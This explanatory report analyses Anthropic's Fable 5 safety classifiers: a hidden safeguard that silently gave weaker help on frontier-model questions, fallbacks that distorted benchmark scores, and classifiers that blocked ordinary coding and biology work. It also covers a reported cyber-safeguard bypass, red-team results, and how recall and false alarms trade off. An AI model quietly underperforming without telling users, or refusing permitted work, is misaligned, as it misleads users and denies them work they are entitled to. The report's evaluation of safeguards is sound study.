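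Another complaint concerned a safeguard that made Fable 5 give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic apologized within two days and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

Anthropic had hidden this safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust. A hidden one could be narrower and, according to the company, produce very few false positives. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. The change also let users notice and report mistakes, which they couldn't do before.

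### How fallback distorted benchmark scores

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how organizations that test AI models decided which model's answers to score. Through Anthropic's API, a flagged question got no answer unless the tester had turned on fallback to another model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 took over automatically and the switch was recorded in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

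Vals AI, a testing company, calculated its scores both ways.

| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The classifiers barely affected the overall index, but on the science questions Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference between the two science scores means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the science questions after the classifiers blocked Fable 5. The higher score is a fair guide to what a user with fallback receives, but neither score is a good measure of Fable 5's own knowledge of science.

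Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and published a blended score. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, not far from the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 achieved in the main comparison. The overall rate was 22.0%. (A 35% share of diverted tasks would give about 21%, so the published figures may not all refer to the same set of tasks.)

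The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want Anthropic to keep its private questions. Anthropic had begun storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives.

### The June cyber classifier

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

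The 99% figure is recall on a single known technique. By Anthropic's account, that technique had given access only to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the new classifier prevented little direct harm and made work harder for people debugging their own code. But the report had already led to a suspension that affected every user, and Anthropic had strong reasons to block the technique regardless of its direct danger.

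Some users thought the model that returned in July was less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmark soon showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic replaced the near-total block on biology with the narrower rules described earlier. In its own tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The new classifier reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform on 6 August and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services later. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

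The weaker model that answered flagged biology questions had also improved. It was now Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so each remaining false alarm was probably less of a problem for the user.

An 85% cut in fallbacks can leave the miss rate unchanged or raise it sharply. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 10 were harmful, and the new one flags 150 of them. If those 150 include all 10 harmful requests, harmless fallbacks drop from 990 to 140 and no additional harmful requests get through. If they include only 5, harmless fallbacks drop to 145, but the classifier misses half of the harmful requests it used to catch. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish a miss rate with the announcement.

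### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber safeguards, as quoted by Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell. Kelly describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct ones too. The comparison is with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5. If that means the classifier from the end of June, part of the reduction only reverses the extra false alarms that classifier had introduced.

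Part of it also comes from a policy change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, while its classifiers still block searches for them in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own software's source code, which attackers often lack.

The old rule depended on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is hard to determine from the request, because "find the bugs in this file" is the same request whether the bugs are obvious or subtle. The form of the code is much easier to recognize, so the new rule probably made the classifier's task easier as well as allowing more requests.

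Part of the reduction came from fewer false positives rather than from the policy change. Anthropic collected cyber-related sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. Anthropic had already intended to allow defensive tasks such as secure coding and patching under the old rules, so blocking them was an error. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this work than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

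In Anthropic's automated attack test, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. The combination of fewer false alarms and similar resistance is the strongest public sign that Anthropic improved the classifiers rather than only loosening their setting.

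The safeguards still lowered performance. The paddo blog notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the two models share the same weights, comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards much better than comparing Fable with another company's model.

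Axios also listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the improvements in this release. That seems to be the August reduction rather than a second one, because Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1.

### Billing and the November release

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, which Anthropic describes as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Cyber requests blocked at that stage remain free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who sends thousands of test requests has to pay for them.

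Charging also makes each false alarm worse for an honest user, so it makes sense to limit it to classifiers that rarely make mistakes. But the policy determines what counts as a mistake. A drug designer doing legitimate work may ask a question that triggers a fallback. If Anthropic's rules block that category of question, the flag counts as correct, so the low false positive rate for biology doesn't include it.

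Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's help page lists the same blocked categories and fallback models for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Organizations with legitimate needs in these fields can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programs (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Verification can solve a problem that retuning can't, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests.

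### Three kinds of change

Suppose a cyber classifier flags 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 600 are searches for flaws in source code, 300 are ordinary debugging and 100 are attempts to write exploits. The policy forbids the searches and the exploit attempts. The operator wants fewer flags and has three ways to get them.

Raising the threshold enough to remove 600 flags would let through some debugging, some searches and probably some exploits. False alarms would fall and misses would rise, because changing the threshold only moves the classifier along the same ROC curve.

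A better classifier could stop flagging the debugging requests and also catch exploits that the old one missed, with no change in policy. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% caught 82% of attacks. If retraining moved the mean score of attacks from 4 to 4.5, the whole curve would shift, and the operator could halve the false positive rate to 0.05% and still raise recall to 89%.

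Permitting the searches removes 600 flags, a 60% reduction. People debugging code are still flagged as often as before, and the classifier catches the same number of exploits. The measured error rates may change a lot, but only because the operator now counts different requests as harmful, so the change isn't evidence of a better classifier. Permitting the searches can still be the right decision if the old policy's benefits didn't justify the useful work it blocked.

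Most of Anthropic's changes mixed these methods.

| Change | Main kind | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visible safeguard for frontier model development, June | Wider margin | Anthropic expected more false alarms |
| Cyber classifier retrained after the Amazon report, June | In effect, a wider margin | Blocked over 99% of one technique, with more false alarms in coding |
| Biology rules rewritten and classifier retrained, August | New rules and probably better separation | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
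| Source-code searches permitted, September | New definition of harm | Part of the 60% fall in cyber interventions |
| Fewer blocks on defensive coding, September | Probably better separation | Significantly fewer blocks, similar resistance to attack |

Retraining alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier will better separate harmful requests from benign ones. Anthropic's new June cyber classifier reportedly had better recall on one technique but raised more false alarms elsewhere, much as if Anthropic had lowered the threshold for one kind of request.

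### What outsiders can't measure

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how the miss rate changed between June and November. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 includes a recall test on harmful cyber requests, but the classifiers "fully saturate" it. They already get the top score, so the test can't reveal a small decline on harder attacks.

Independent evidence on recall is limited. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that in a test by the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, Fable 5 passed all 181 offensive steps to Opus 4.8. That result would still allow a miss rate of about 1.6% if the steps were independent, but steps within one session are not, and one tester covers only some kinds of attack. The red-team results for Fable 5.1 are more extensive, but 74 hours of failed attempts don't show what a patient attacker could do in months.

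The false positive rate per request is also unknown. The 5% figure counts sessions and includes correct flags, and the 85% and 60% figures are relative reductions in fallbacks or interventions.

Public pressure pushes more toward reducing false alarms than toward catching attacks, because users complain about false alarms, while attackers who get through have no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic could correct some of this imbalance by running the old and new classifiers on the same held-out set of difficult attacks and harmless requests, then publishing the rates of false alarms and missed attacks under the old and new policies.
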